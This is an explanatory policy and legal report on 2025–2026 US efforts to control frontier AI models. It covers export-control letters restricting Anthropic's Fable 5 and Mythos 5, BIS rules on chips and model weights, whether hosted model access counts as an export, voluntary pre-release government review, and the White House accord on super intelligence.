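Nvidia then designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that the H20 also needed a license because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later, it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion, then recorded $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter.

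In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licenses. In August it became known that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales, an arrangement the regulations did not obviously provide for. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, so Nvidia recovered little of the business. BIS later turned to a published rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which it reviews applications to export certain chips to China case by case.

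The closest precedent for Anthropic may be the letters that BIS sent in late May 2025 to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the leading suppliers of chip-design software, because they restricted software and were soon withdrawn. The letters required the companies to get licenses to supply customers in China. Synopsys received its letter on May 29, halted sales there and suspended its financial forecasts. On July 2, BIS withdrew the requirement with immediate effect, and the suppliers began to restore their customers' access. The withdrawal was part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its own restrictions on rare earth exports, and it did not depend on the companies making their software safer. In September, Synopsys told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new chip-design projects in China.

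All these companies complied immediately, as Anthropic did. But they lost mainly Chinese business and could still sell everywhere else, whereas Anthropic lost every customer of two products. The route to relief also varied. Nvidia negotiated over licenses in 2025, the software suppliers benefited from a bargain between two governments, and Anthropic offered new safeguards and cooperation. A recipient therefore can't assume that fixing the stated problem will end the restriction.

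Just Security notes that such letters often precede broader public restrictions, as the 2022 letters did. No such restrictions have followed the June letter so far, and the published rules on models have become less restrictive.

### What the published rules say about models

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was mostly about chips, but BIS also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, those whose developers do not publish the weights. The control had its own entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091.

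The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Exporters needed a license to send these weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would presume that applications should be denied, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). King & Spalding, a law firm, notes that the control did not cover smaller closed models or any open-weight models, but could cover weights produced abroad on chips made with U.S. technology. The rule also created a license exception for some transfers of controlled weights.

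Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally repeal it, however, so it stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the announcement in a decision that Senator Elizabeth Warren had printed in the Congressional Record (2026). GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, because it suspended obligations for a whole industry, and that BIS therefore had to submit it to Congress.

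When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still contained 4E091, a control on the weights of the largest models, but officials had orders to ignore it. Enforcing it would probably not have achieved what he wanted. It would have stopped Anthropic from sending Fable's weights to a data center abroad, but not from serving a user in Paris from a data center in Virginia, because someone who uses a hosted model receives its answers but not its weights.

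BIS removed entry 4E091 on November 19, 2026, when its interim final rule on remote access to chips took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the entry among the rescinded provisions, and Holland & Knight adds that BIS also rescinded the related rule on weights produced abroad. BIS kept a few of the Diffusion Rule's provisions, but they concern chips.

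There is therefore no longer a published control specifically for model weights. Weights can still come under the general provisions of Part 744 if they are subject to the EAR, so a developer that knowingly sent them to the GRU would need a license even without a letter. BIS can also still write to a developer, as it did in June. Congress and the public can read the general provisions, but they don't know when officials will use the power to inform.

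Instead of sending letters, BIS could publish a control that shows every developer where the threshold is. Mayer Brown suggests that it could do this under 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the control list, once it has worked out which technical features make a model worrying. Kessler told the House committee that he expects more rules on frontier model releases, according to S&P Global. He also said that BIS can restrict the models of developers who don't follow the route in Trump's June order, and that developers now know this. The order describes the route as voluntary, but a developer has to take that remark seriously.

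Imposing a requirement by letter instead of by published rule may also limit what Congress can do. Agencies must submit most rules to both houses, which can then use a fast procedure to overturn them. In the Diffusion decision, GAO explained that this duty does not cover a rule "of particular applicability", meaning one addressed to an identified company and tailored to its circumstances. GAO was not considering "is informed" letters, but they fit this description well. If the exception applies, officials did not have to report to Congress that they were restricting one company's flagship product, even though they had to report that they would not enforce restrictions on an industry.

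Even a published rule can come without fair warning. The November rule took effect the day BIS published it, although the public has until January 19, 2027, to comment. The rule also reinterpreted a control from October 2023, which restricted chip exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Many companies thought that Chinese customers could still rent computing power in third countries. BIS now says that the older control already applied where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center, and it has invited violators to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks BIS for presenting a new restriction as one that had existed for years.

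### Chips as a lever on developers

A developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and more to serve its customers. Officials who control the supply of chips can therefore put pressure on a developer without writing to it.

The November rule extends that pressure to rented computing power. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which is unusual for an export regulation. Its central provision, the new section 744.24, requires a supplier to get a license for advanced chips that it knows are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. The requirement applies to data centers anywhere in the world.

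The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of these chips, a small number for frontier training. An operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites, because BIS adds the sites' performance together.

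According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers must obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, including who owns them. If the data center refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The rule also covers customers outside China that train models for a Chinese company. BIS will consider license applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial under section 744.22.

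The license requirement also covers chips already in place. A foreign data center that starts serving Chinese developers above the threshold needs authorization for the change, and centers that were doing so before November 19 have 90 days to get a license. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also gave itself the power to notify a party that specified items need a license because of an unacceptable risk that they will end up in such a data center.

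Chinese developers are the main target. MeriTalk reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, in a letter to Lutnick, cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. The same article describes how the government can put pressure on developers through a supplier. In 2024, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected diversion of chips. Commerce sought Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list in June. The two departments mention no order to do so in their account. The inquiry alone may have led Nvidia to stop the sales, although Nvidia could also have had its own reasons.

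American developers are less exposed to chip license requirements, because a chip that stays in a U.S. data center for an American company's own use doesn't cross a border, and many of the largest clusters are in the United States. A developer that wants to build data centers abroad depends more on Commerce. The November rule added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted recipients with U.S. headquarters as long as the exporter files monthly reports. BIS could narrow that exemption or add countries, so a company planning a data center in Malaysia has reason to stay on good terms with the department.

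Even so, cutting off a developer's supply of new chips is a poor way to recall a model. It can delay the next training run or limit how many customers the developer can serve, but a trained model will keep running on chips the developer already has. If Lutnick had written to Nvidia instead of Anthropic on June 12, Fable 5 would still have been available the next morning.

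## Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's June letter required a license to export two models, but customers of a hosted model receive only its answers. Whether the letter could lawfully apply to these customers depends on what counts as an export, and BIS's advice since 2009 mostly suggests that it could not.

### What counts as an export

Part 734 of the export regulations, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, defines an export first of all as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Emailing a file to Paris is an export, and so is carrying it there on a laptop, whether the recipient is French or American.

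Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A release to an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen is therefore treated as an export to Canada.

BIS revised several key definitions in a rule published in the Federal Register (2016). Technology means information, such as a blueprint, that someone needs to develop, produce, operate or repair a product. Source code is program text as programmers write it, while object code is the form a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export.

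A release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either in speech or writing. Just using a product usually reveals neither. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* concludes that a foreign person in the United States can operate a controlled item without a license, but may need one to receive the technology behind it.

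The regulatory definition of "foreign person" excludes permanent residents ("green card" holders) and protected individuals such as refugees and people with asylum. It includes foreign governments and companies organized under foreign law. Accounts of the June letter use both "foreign person" and "foreign national", and in ordinary speech a green-card holder is a foreign national. If the regulatory definition applies, Anthropic's permanent-resident employees could have kept working with the models.

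### An argument for the letter

The case that Lutnick acted within the law can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items subject to the export regulations.
2. Letting a person query a model exports the model, or releases it to that person.
3. The military-intelligence provision allows BIS to require a license for every destination and every foreign person.

If all three are true, Anthropic needed a license for each of its foreign users.

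The first premise is the easiest to defend, at least for the weights. The regulations cover everything in the United States and everything of U.S. origin abroad, including software and technology that are not on any control list. BIS had also classed the weights of the largest closed models as technology in entry 4E091, which was unenforced but still in the regulations in June.

The regulations exclude published technology and software, meaning anything its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. BIS lists a subscription open to anyone as one example of publication. Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, but a subscription did not include the weights.

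The exclusion makes the first premise false for a model with freely downloadable weights. BIS has written exceptions to the exclusion for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun, but not for model weights. On a literal reading, a developer that received a letter like Lutnick's could therefore escape it by making the model's weights freely downloadable, although BIS would probably call the upload itself an unlicensed export.

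The first premise is limited because export law regulates items, meaning commodities, software and technology. The weights and the program that runs them are items, but a service is not. The argument works only if "the model" means the same thing in both premises, but Anthropic's customers buy a service.

### BIS's advice on cloud services

The second premise conflicts with three advisory opinions that BIS gave to companies. The first, BIS (2009), covers rented computing power, and is the opinion to which BIS made its exception for chips in November 2026. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, because the service itself was not subject to the regulations. But if the provider also sent customers unpublished manuals or technical advice, those would count as technology.

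BIS extended this reasoning to cloud providers' staff in a second opinion in 2011. Under that opinion, as summarized by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a provider does not need deemed-export licenses for foreign administrators who maintain its systems.

The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), comes closest to the case of a hosted model. A company had asked about an online store whose customers use an application in the cloud, with all its features, without downloading it. BIS answered that "there is no export of software". The foreign user sends data to a U.S. server and gets processed data back. Some foreign government users would have needed a license to download the application, which was encryption software, but BIS saw no basis for requiring one when they used it remotely. If Fable is software, sending a prompt from Paris to a server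 in Virginia looks much the same.

However, BIS added that there "may be export of technology" in such an arrangement, without saying what that technology would be. Under the regulations, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination of whether an item is subject to them, and the 2009 opinion warns that different facts may lead to different obligations. The opinions therefore did not bind Lutnick, but he would have had to explain why running a language model for someone differs from running any other program for them.

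BIS kept this reasoning when it first tried to control the training of models in the cloud. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS warned cloud companies against helping Chinese firms train models whose weights fell under 4E091. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) explains that BIS presumed such a service would lead to an unauthorized export of the trained model. The export was still the movement of weights to the customer, and a customer who asks Fable to debug a program receives no weights.

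The letter's wording raises the same doubt. A brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, quotes it as applying to the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States", which closely follows the regulation's definition of an export. IAPS's paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says it is unclear whether these words include remote use. If they don't, Lutnick could have acted within his powers without restricting most of Anthropic's customers.

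Neither side read the letter that way. Anthropic cut off customers' access, and Lutnick's later letter listed organizations that could use Mythos 5 without a license, which would have been largely pointless if remote use had never needed one. Steptoe's explanation of the shutdown describes how the parties behaved, but it assumes that giving a foreign national access to a controlled model is an export.

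### Updates and keys: the Lambda settlement

BIS's October 2026 settlement with Lambda Research gives the second premise some support. Lambda sells software for designing lenses and lighting. According to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026), Lambda settled 66 alleged violations, most of them involving Huawei's Japanese subsidiary and SiCarrier, a company in Shenzhen. Both companies were on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties to whom exports may need a license even if the item has no entry on the Commerce Control List. Lambda's programs had no entry on the Commerce Control List.

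BIS treated every automatic update as a separate export. It counted 47 updates to Huawei Japan and seven to SiCarrier, although SiCarrier had obtained its software before BIS put the company on the list. Five more violations were for USB dongles, small devices that unlock a program, and six were for annual support subscriptions. The last violation was a sale to a Chinese university laboratory without a required statement from the buyer. Lambda, which had reported itself, agreed to a $2 million penalty that it will not have to pay if it follows the settlement and commits no further violations for a year.

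The part about updates applies to a developer that gives customers a copy of a model to run on their own machines, because each new version would be another export. It also applies to the apps people install to reach a hosted model, but these apps do not contain the model. When Anthropic updates Fable itself, it changes files on servers it already uses, and customers receive only different answers.

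The dongles are a better analogy. BIS treated them as "access information". Under the regulations, a company that needs a license to transfer software also needs one to transfer access information if it knows that this will release the software. In December 2024, BIS added a neighboring paragraph under which a software key that gives users "the ability to use" a program needs the same authorization as the program. A customer's login to Fable also gives the ability to use a program, so on a literal reading a license requirement for the model would extend to the login.

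This may be the government's best textual argument, and the paragraph is newer than all three cloud opinions. But it also calls these keys "software license keys", which suggests products that customers install. Lambda's dongles unlocked software that its customers received. A login to a hosted model releases no source code or object code, and BIS would probably have been more explicit if it had meant this paragraph to overturn its 2014 opinion.

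The settlement is also a weak precedent, because Lambda agreed to it and no court tested BIS's reading. Legal 500 warns companies that continuing to give a listed customer cloud access creates risk, but none of the charges it describes concerned cloud access.

### A bill on remote access

Congress is considering a bill that would give BIS clearer power over remote use. The House passed its version on January 12, 2026, and the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes its purpose as "control of remote access of items" under the 2018 export statute. A Senate version by Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden has been pending since December 2025. The Senate had not passed the legislation by mid-November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early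 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The two versions would have very different effects on hosted models. Under the House bill, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), remote access occurs when a foreign person uses a network to reach an item located somewhere else. BIS would then decide by regulation which items and uses to control. IAPS thinks the bill appears broad enough to cover finished software services, which would include hosted models.

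The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure, only items on the Commerce Control List, and only users connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would not have supported the June letter, because Fable is a finished service with no entry of its own on the list and Lutnick's requirement applied worldwide. IAPS wants the Senate to include platforms on which customers train or operate models, but still cover only listed items.

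The bill's existence is some evidence against the second premise. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) says that the 2018 statute "does not explicitly address remote access", and WilmerHale notes that BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra power. This evidence is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes propose a law only to remove doubt, and courts usually give little weight to bills that have not passed.

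In November, BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips without waiting for the Senate. Even if that was lawful, it doesn't mean BIS can restrict remote access to models. The November rule is based on the export of hardware to a foreign data center, and it restricts what the data center may do with that hardware. When a model stays on a server in Virginia, there is no comparable export on which to base a restriction.

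### Every destination and every foreign person

The third premise has another problem besides the mismatch between "specific" exports and a worldwide requirement. Under the definitions, releasing technology to a French engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to France, which is not one of the countries whose military intelligence the provision names. BIS can still argue that the engineer might pass the technology on to one of those countries, but it would have to make that argument about every foreign person in the United States, whatever their job or background.

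Other BIS rules are much less strict about employees. A foreign company that lawfully holds U.S. technology can, under certain conditions, share it with regular staff who are citizens only of close U.S. allies. The unenforced control on model weights also exempted permanent, regular employees from its deemed-export requirement, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). Lutnick's first letter had no such exemption for Anthropic's staff. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the letter's deemed-export controls "just absurd", Steptoe reports.

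Section 744.6 of the regulations offered another route that avoided the second premise. It restricts what Americans may do for certain foreign weapons programs and military-intelligence bodies, even when the Americans export nothing. In its 2009 opinion, BIS said that the section covers cloud services if the provider knows the services will directly assist a forbidden activity. An American developer that knowingly ran a model for the GRU could therefore break the law without exporting anything. But the rule is about forbidden customers, so it would not have justified requiring a license for every foreigner who used Fable.

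### Four hard cases

The letter's case is strongest for someone like an Anthropic engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa and can open the files that hold the weights. If weights are technology, as BIS classed them in 2025, showing them to her is a deemed export. Anthropic could reply that weights are more like object code, since no human can read them as instructions, and that showing her object code inside the United States would not be a deemed export. That argument would not cover the methods used to train the model, which are technology in the ordinary sense. But if she only types questions into the finished model, she learns no more about how it works than a customer does.

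The government has a much weaker case when a customer in Paris sends prompts to a model in Virginia. The weights stay in Virginia, and the 2014 opinion seems to apply almost directly. The government would have to rely on the paragraph about keys, the unexplained remark about an export of technology, or a new interpretation. If Anthropic served the same customer from a data center in Ireland, it would already have exported the weights by sending them there. The letter would plainly cover that transfer, whether or not the customer used the model.

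The third case is an answer that contains controlled technical data. Suppose the customer in Paris asks how to make a restricted aircraft part, and the model works out an unpublished method. That answer is technology, and it has left the United States. New code that exploits a software flaw is software, and it too has left the country when the customer receives it, even if the model stays here. This theory fits the government's worry about hacking better than the idea that every conversation exports Fable. But it covers only some answers. Under the regulations, neither a soup recipe nor a method repeated from a published textbook is technology.

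It is also unclear who the exporter would be. In 2009, BIS reasoned that the user of a cloud service gets the main benefit of the resulting data, so the provider is not normally the exporter of that data. But the providers in that opinion could not see what program the customer was running. A model developer supplies the program and can screen the answers, so BIS would have some reason to treat the developer differently.

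A U.S. citizen who takes a copy of the weights to London exports them, because the definition of an export depends on where the item goes. If she only queries the model from London, she needs a license only if the second premise is true. In New York she could use the model without a license, unless she was acting for a foreign company, which might then count as the recipient.

### How a ban on foreigners became a shutdown

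CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a shutdown for the general public. But Anthropic could not tell which users the order covered. An internet address gives a rough location and a payment card identifies the issuing bank, but neither reveals that one user in Boston is a German student, or that another has a green card and so is not legally a foreign person. In 2009, BIS had told cloud providers that they did not need to ask users about this.

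Even asking every account holder would not have been enough, because many people use a model through software that another company has built on it, and the developer may know only that company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) mentions internal business tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a model. If a bank in Chicago builds Fable into its customer database, Anthropic cannot tell whether the clerk using it is Canadian. Every such business would have had to check its own users, and the requirement took effect immediately.

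Even very accurate nationality checks would give some foreign users unlicensed access. If a hypothetical model had 10 million foreign users, checks that missed 1% of them would let 100,000 people through, and checks that missed 0.01% would still let 1,000 through. The checks would also work worst on the people the order was meant to stop, because a foreign intelligence officer can use a stolen or borrowed identity, while a student who has no reason to lie will usually give the right passport.

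An honest effort would not necessarily protect the developer, because civil penalties do not depend on intent. If BIS counted one violation for each of the 100,000 people, the maximum penalty would exceed $37 billion. The Lambda settlement suggests that actual penalties would be far lower, but in that case BIS counted a single customer's updates separately.

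## Voluntary requests and review before release

Within two weeks of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, the White House had persuaded OpenAI, without using export law, to hold back a model of similar ability. OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to a small group of customers that officials had approved, and released it generally on July 9, 2026. Officials who make a request claim no legal power, so they don't have to show that hosted access is an export. But a request leaves outsiders with little to examine, since there is no regulation and often no letter.

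### The request about GPT-5.6

According to Gold, both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. Altman told his staff about the customer-by-customer approvals in a June 25 memo and promised to work with the government and the industry on "a more sustainable approach" for later models. OpenAI declined to comment to CNN. A White House official said only that the administration continued to work with developers on "shared approaches", and neither confirmed nor denied that it was approving customers.

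Officials named no statute or regulation, so the request created no legal duty. It is unclear what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. No official is known to have mentioned a penalty. But when Altman wrote his memo, Anthropic's two best models were still offline, and the administration regarded GPT-5.6 as their equal. OpenAI would have known, without being told, that Lutnick could send it the same letter that afternoon.

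OpenAI may not have agreed out of fear. Gold's source said the company saw the limited release as a path to a public launch, at a "strange moment" when no real federal framework for new models existed. But a company that accepts a limit for that reason presumably thinks refusing could delay or prevent the launch. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but that is little evidence of how free it felt to do so.

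The request was also easier to grant than a request to withdraw a model would have been. Nobody was using GPT-5.6 yet, so customers waited two more weeks for it, whereas Anthropic's customers lost a model they had already built into their work.

### What the June order provides

When OpenAI agreed to the limits, officials had not yet written the framework called for by Trump's June 2 executive order on voluntary review. The published order applies to "covered frontier models", defined as models whose ability in cyber operations exceeds a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in consultation with other officials. The definition does not include other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

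The tests behind the threshold are classified, so a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered. Officials may share results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Under the old, unenforced control on model weights, a developer could have checked its own training records against a published number of computing operations.

A developer that wants to take part first asks the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in important systems before attackers have the same tool.

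Under the order, the 30-day period comes before a developer releases a model to partners, which happens before public release. News reports, including from CBS News, often describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that follows every step could wait far longer than 30 days to release it to the general public, or much less if officials finish early.

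Developers had already won a concession on timing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. CBS News reported that Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

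The order contains no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part. Its section on frontier models also includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing. But a developer that felt forced into the review could not sue based on this disclaimer alone, because Trump included the usual clause that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

Officials can still use other powers to penalize developers that don't participate. Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told Congress in July that his bureau can restrict the models of developers who do not follow the order's route. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to "de facto mandatory in practice" because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Ropes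 & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form". Kessler's remark gives a concrete basis for these lawyers' doubts about whether participation is voluntary in practice.

### Testing at the Commerce Department

The order does not specify who will examine a model during the 30 days. It refers only to access for the federal government, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order has no specifics on safety testing. The Commerce Department already had a voluntary testing program, run by CAISI.

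CAISI's program depends on agreements with individual developers. Its predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The companies agreed to give the institute's researchers access to major new models before and after release, and to work with them on ways to assess and reduce risks.

CAISI cannot stop a release if it finds a problem. It can tell the developer, who may want to fix the problem, and other officials, who may have the power to act. A good result doesn't protect the developer from later restrictions. Government testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch, but the department that houses CAISI still restricted the model three days after the launch.

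Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center's budget is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, and that in April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics of this arrangement fear the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others think closer contact with the president could bring the center more money. Outsiders will have trouble telling which is happening as long as the center publishes no research. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing.

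### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Accounts differ on how much the developers knew. The Croatian news site tportal, citing Axios, reports in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details as the White House prepared to brief them on August 4. Both accounts can be true if the final version differed from the draft or the companies had seen only part of it.

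Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. Companies that the White House had not invited to the briefing might have to decide whether to volunteer without being able to read the rules.

In September, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". The public knows about the review only because he mentioned it. CBS News reported on September 10 that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

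Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's complaint about a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration set up the review without any legal authority and now chooses which companies can release their products.

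The argument about authority works only if the review is not really voluntary, because a president would need a statute to require companies to submit their models for review, but not to request it.

Allen, who had not seen the framework either, also describes it as covering models whose developers do not release their code. If he is right, it leaves out openly released models, for which review before release matters most because nobody can recall them afterwards.

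The framework had still not appeared by early November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. It answered on October 30 with a letter and an index of the withheld records, both of which Protect Democracy posted. According to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and released none. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether officials were entitled to withhold the records.

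The index lists the "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" as seven pages long and dated July 31. One of the grounds for withholding it is Exemption 1, which protects properly classified national security information. Yet in August a White House official had told Axios that being unclassified did not mean something would be published, which suggested that at least part of the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been about the process in general.

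Protect Democracy had also asked for records on the legal authority for the framework. The government pointed to a May 24 draft executive order, which includes a discussion between the White House cyber office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authorities. That discussion took place more than two months before the framework was finished, and it may have settled only that a president can invite developers to take part. The lawyers may never have considered what officials could do to a developer that declined.

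### Who chooses the first customers

The other 28 records are emails and one Commerce Department letter in which officials told AI developers which trusted partners they had cleared for access to a covered model before its release. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House cyber office. So a developer appears to submit a customer list, wait for officials to review it, and then learn by email which customers it may give early access.

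This closely resembles Altman's "customer by customer" description. The earliest record dates from June 25, the day of his memo, and the latest from September 17. The index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, does not identify the developer in each case, so nobody can match a particular email to GPT-5.6. But officials were clearing customers five weeks before they finished the framework, and the practice continued after OpenAI released that model to everyone.

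Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, cites a July CNBC report in which two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had run a similar program called Daybreak. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

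The White House can defend this answer by distinguishing early access from public release. The June order provides only for officials and developers to choose early partners together, and a developer that does this has not asked permission to sell to everyone else later. The distinction holds for GPT-5.6, which reached the public after two weeks. It is weaker for Mythos 5, which stayed limited to approved organizations even after Lutnick lifted his license requirement, so approving its customers in effect meant approving its release.

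Lutnick's use of the word "approve" for Fable 5 shows that at least one cabinet member was comfortable with the idea of officials approving releases. He was ending a legal restriction at the time, so it doesn't show that officials approve releases under the voluntary system.

CNBC's sources said the government made these decisions through a program called Gold Eagle, the name of the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump had ordered the Treasury Department to form within 30 days. The order gives the clearinghouse the narrower job of helping AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, coordinate their searches for software flaws. It is also meant to confirm that reported flaws are real and help distribute the repairs, starting with the most urgent.

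That list does not include deciding who may use a model, though a roster of trusted defenders would be useful for both purposes. The order describes cooperation with the clearinghouse as voluntary too. But if early access to the best models depends on joining, a bank that wants to find its weaknesses before criminals do has a strong reason to accept any conditions of membership. Protect Democracy asked for the terms of participation, but the index contains no record described that way.

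The cyber office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the U.S. government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The request goes beyond the published order, which does not mention foreign testers.

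Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model, saying the model was available only to a set of U.S. organizations. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra before release. American testers may have had Astra first, so OpenAI did not necessarily defy the White House. But the policy affected which government could examine a model, and it became public only through a leak to reporters.

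### The accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text with four layers of checks inside each company:

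- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

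Government officials have no role in these checks, which give them no say over a release. The auditor reports to the board of the company that hired it.

The accord isn't legally enforceable either. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord's text leaves open turning the steps into law "over time". The article adds that some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the rest.

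The voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made to President Joe Biden in 2023 offer some guide to how long such an accord might last. They included a commitment to test systems internally and externally. After Trump's election in 2024, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. These responses are weak evidence that any company broke its commitments, and MIT Technology Review had earlier found progress on security testing. It found less progress on public reporting, which outsiders need to check the other commitments.

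The accord could still affect private lawsuits, as the title of Schildkraut (2026), *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care*, suggests. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and an injured person could cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does. But such a case usually comes after someone has been harmed, so it would do little to stop a release.

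Officials met the signatories on December 3 and set deadlines. According to a Reuters report published by CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They also committed to minimum standards for these controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

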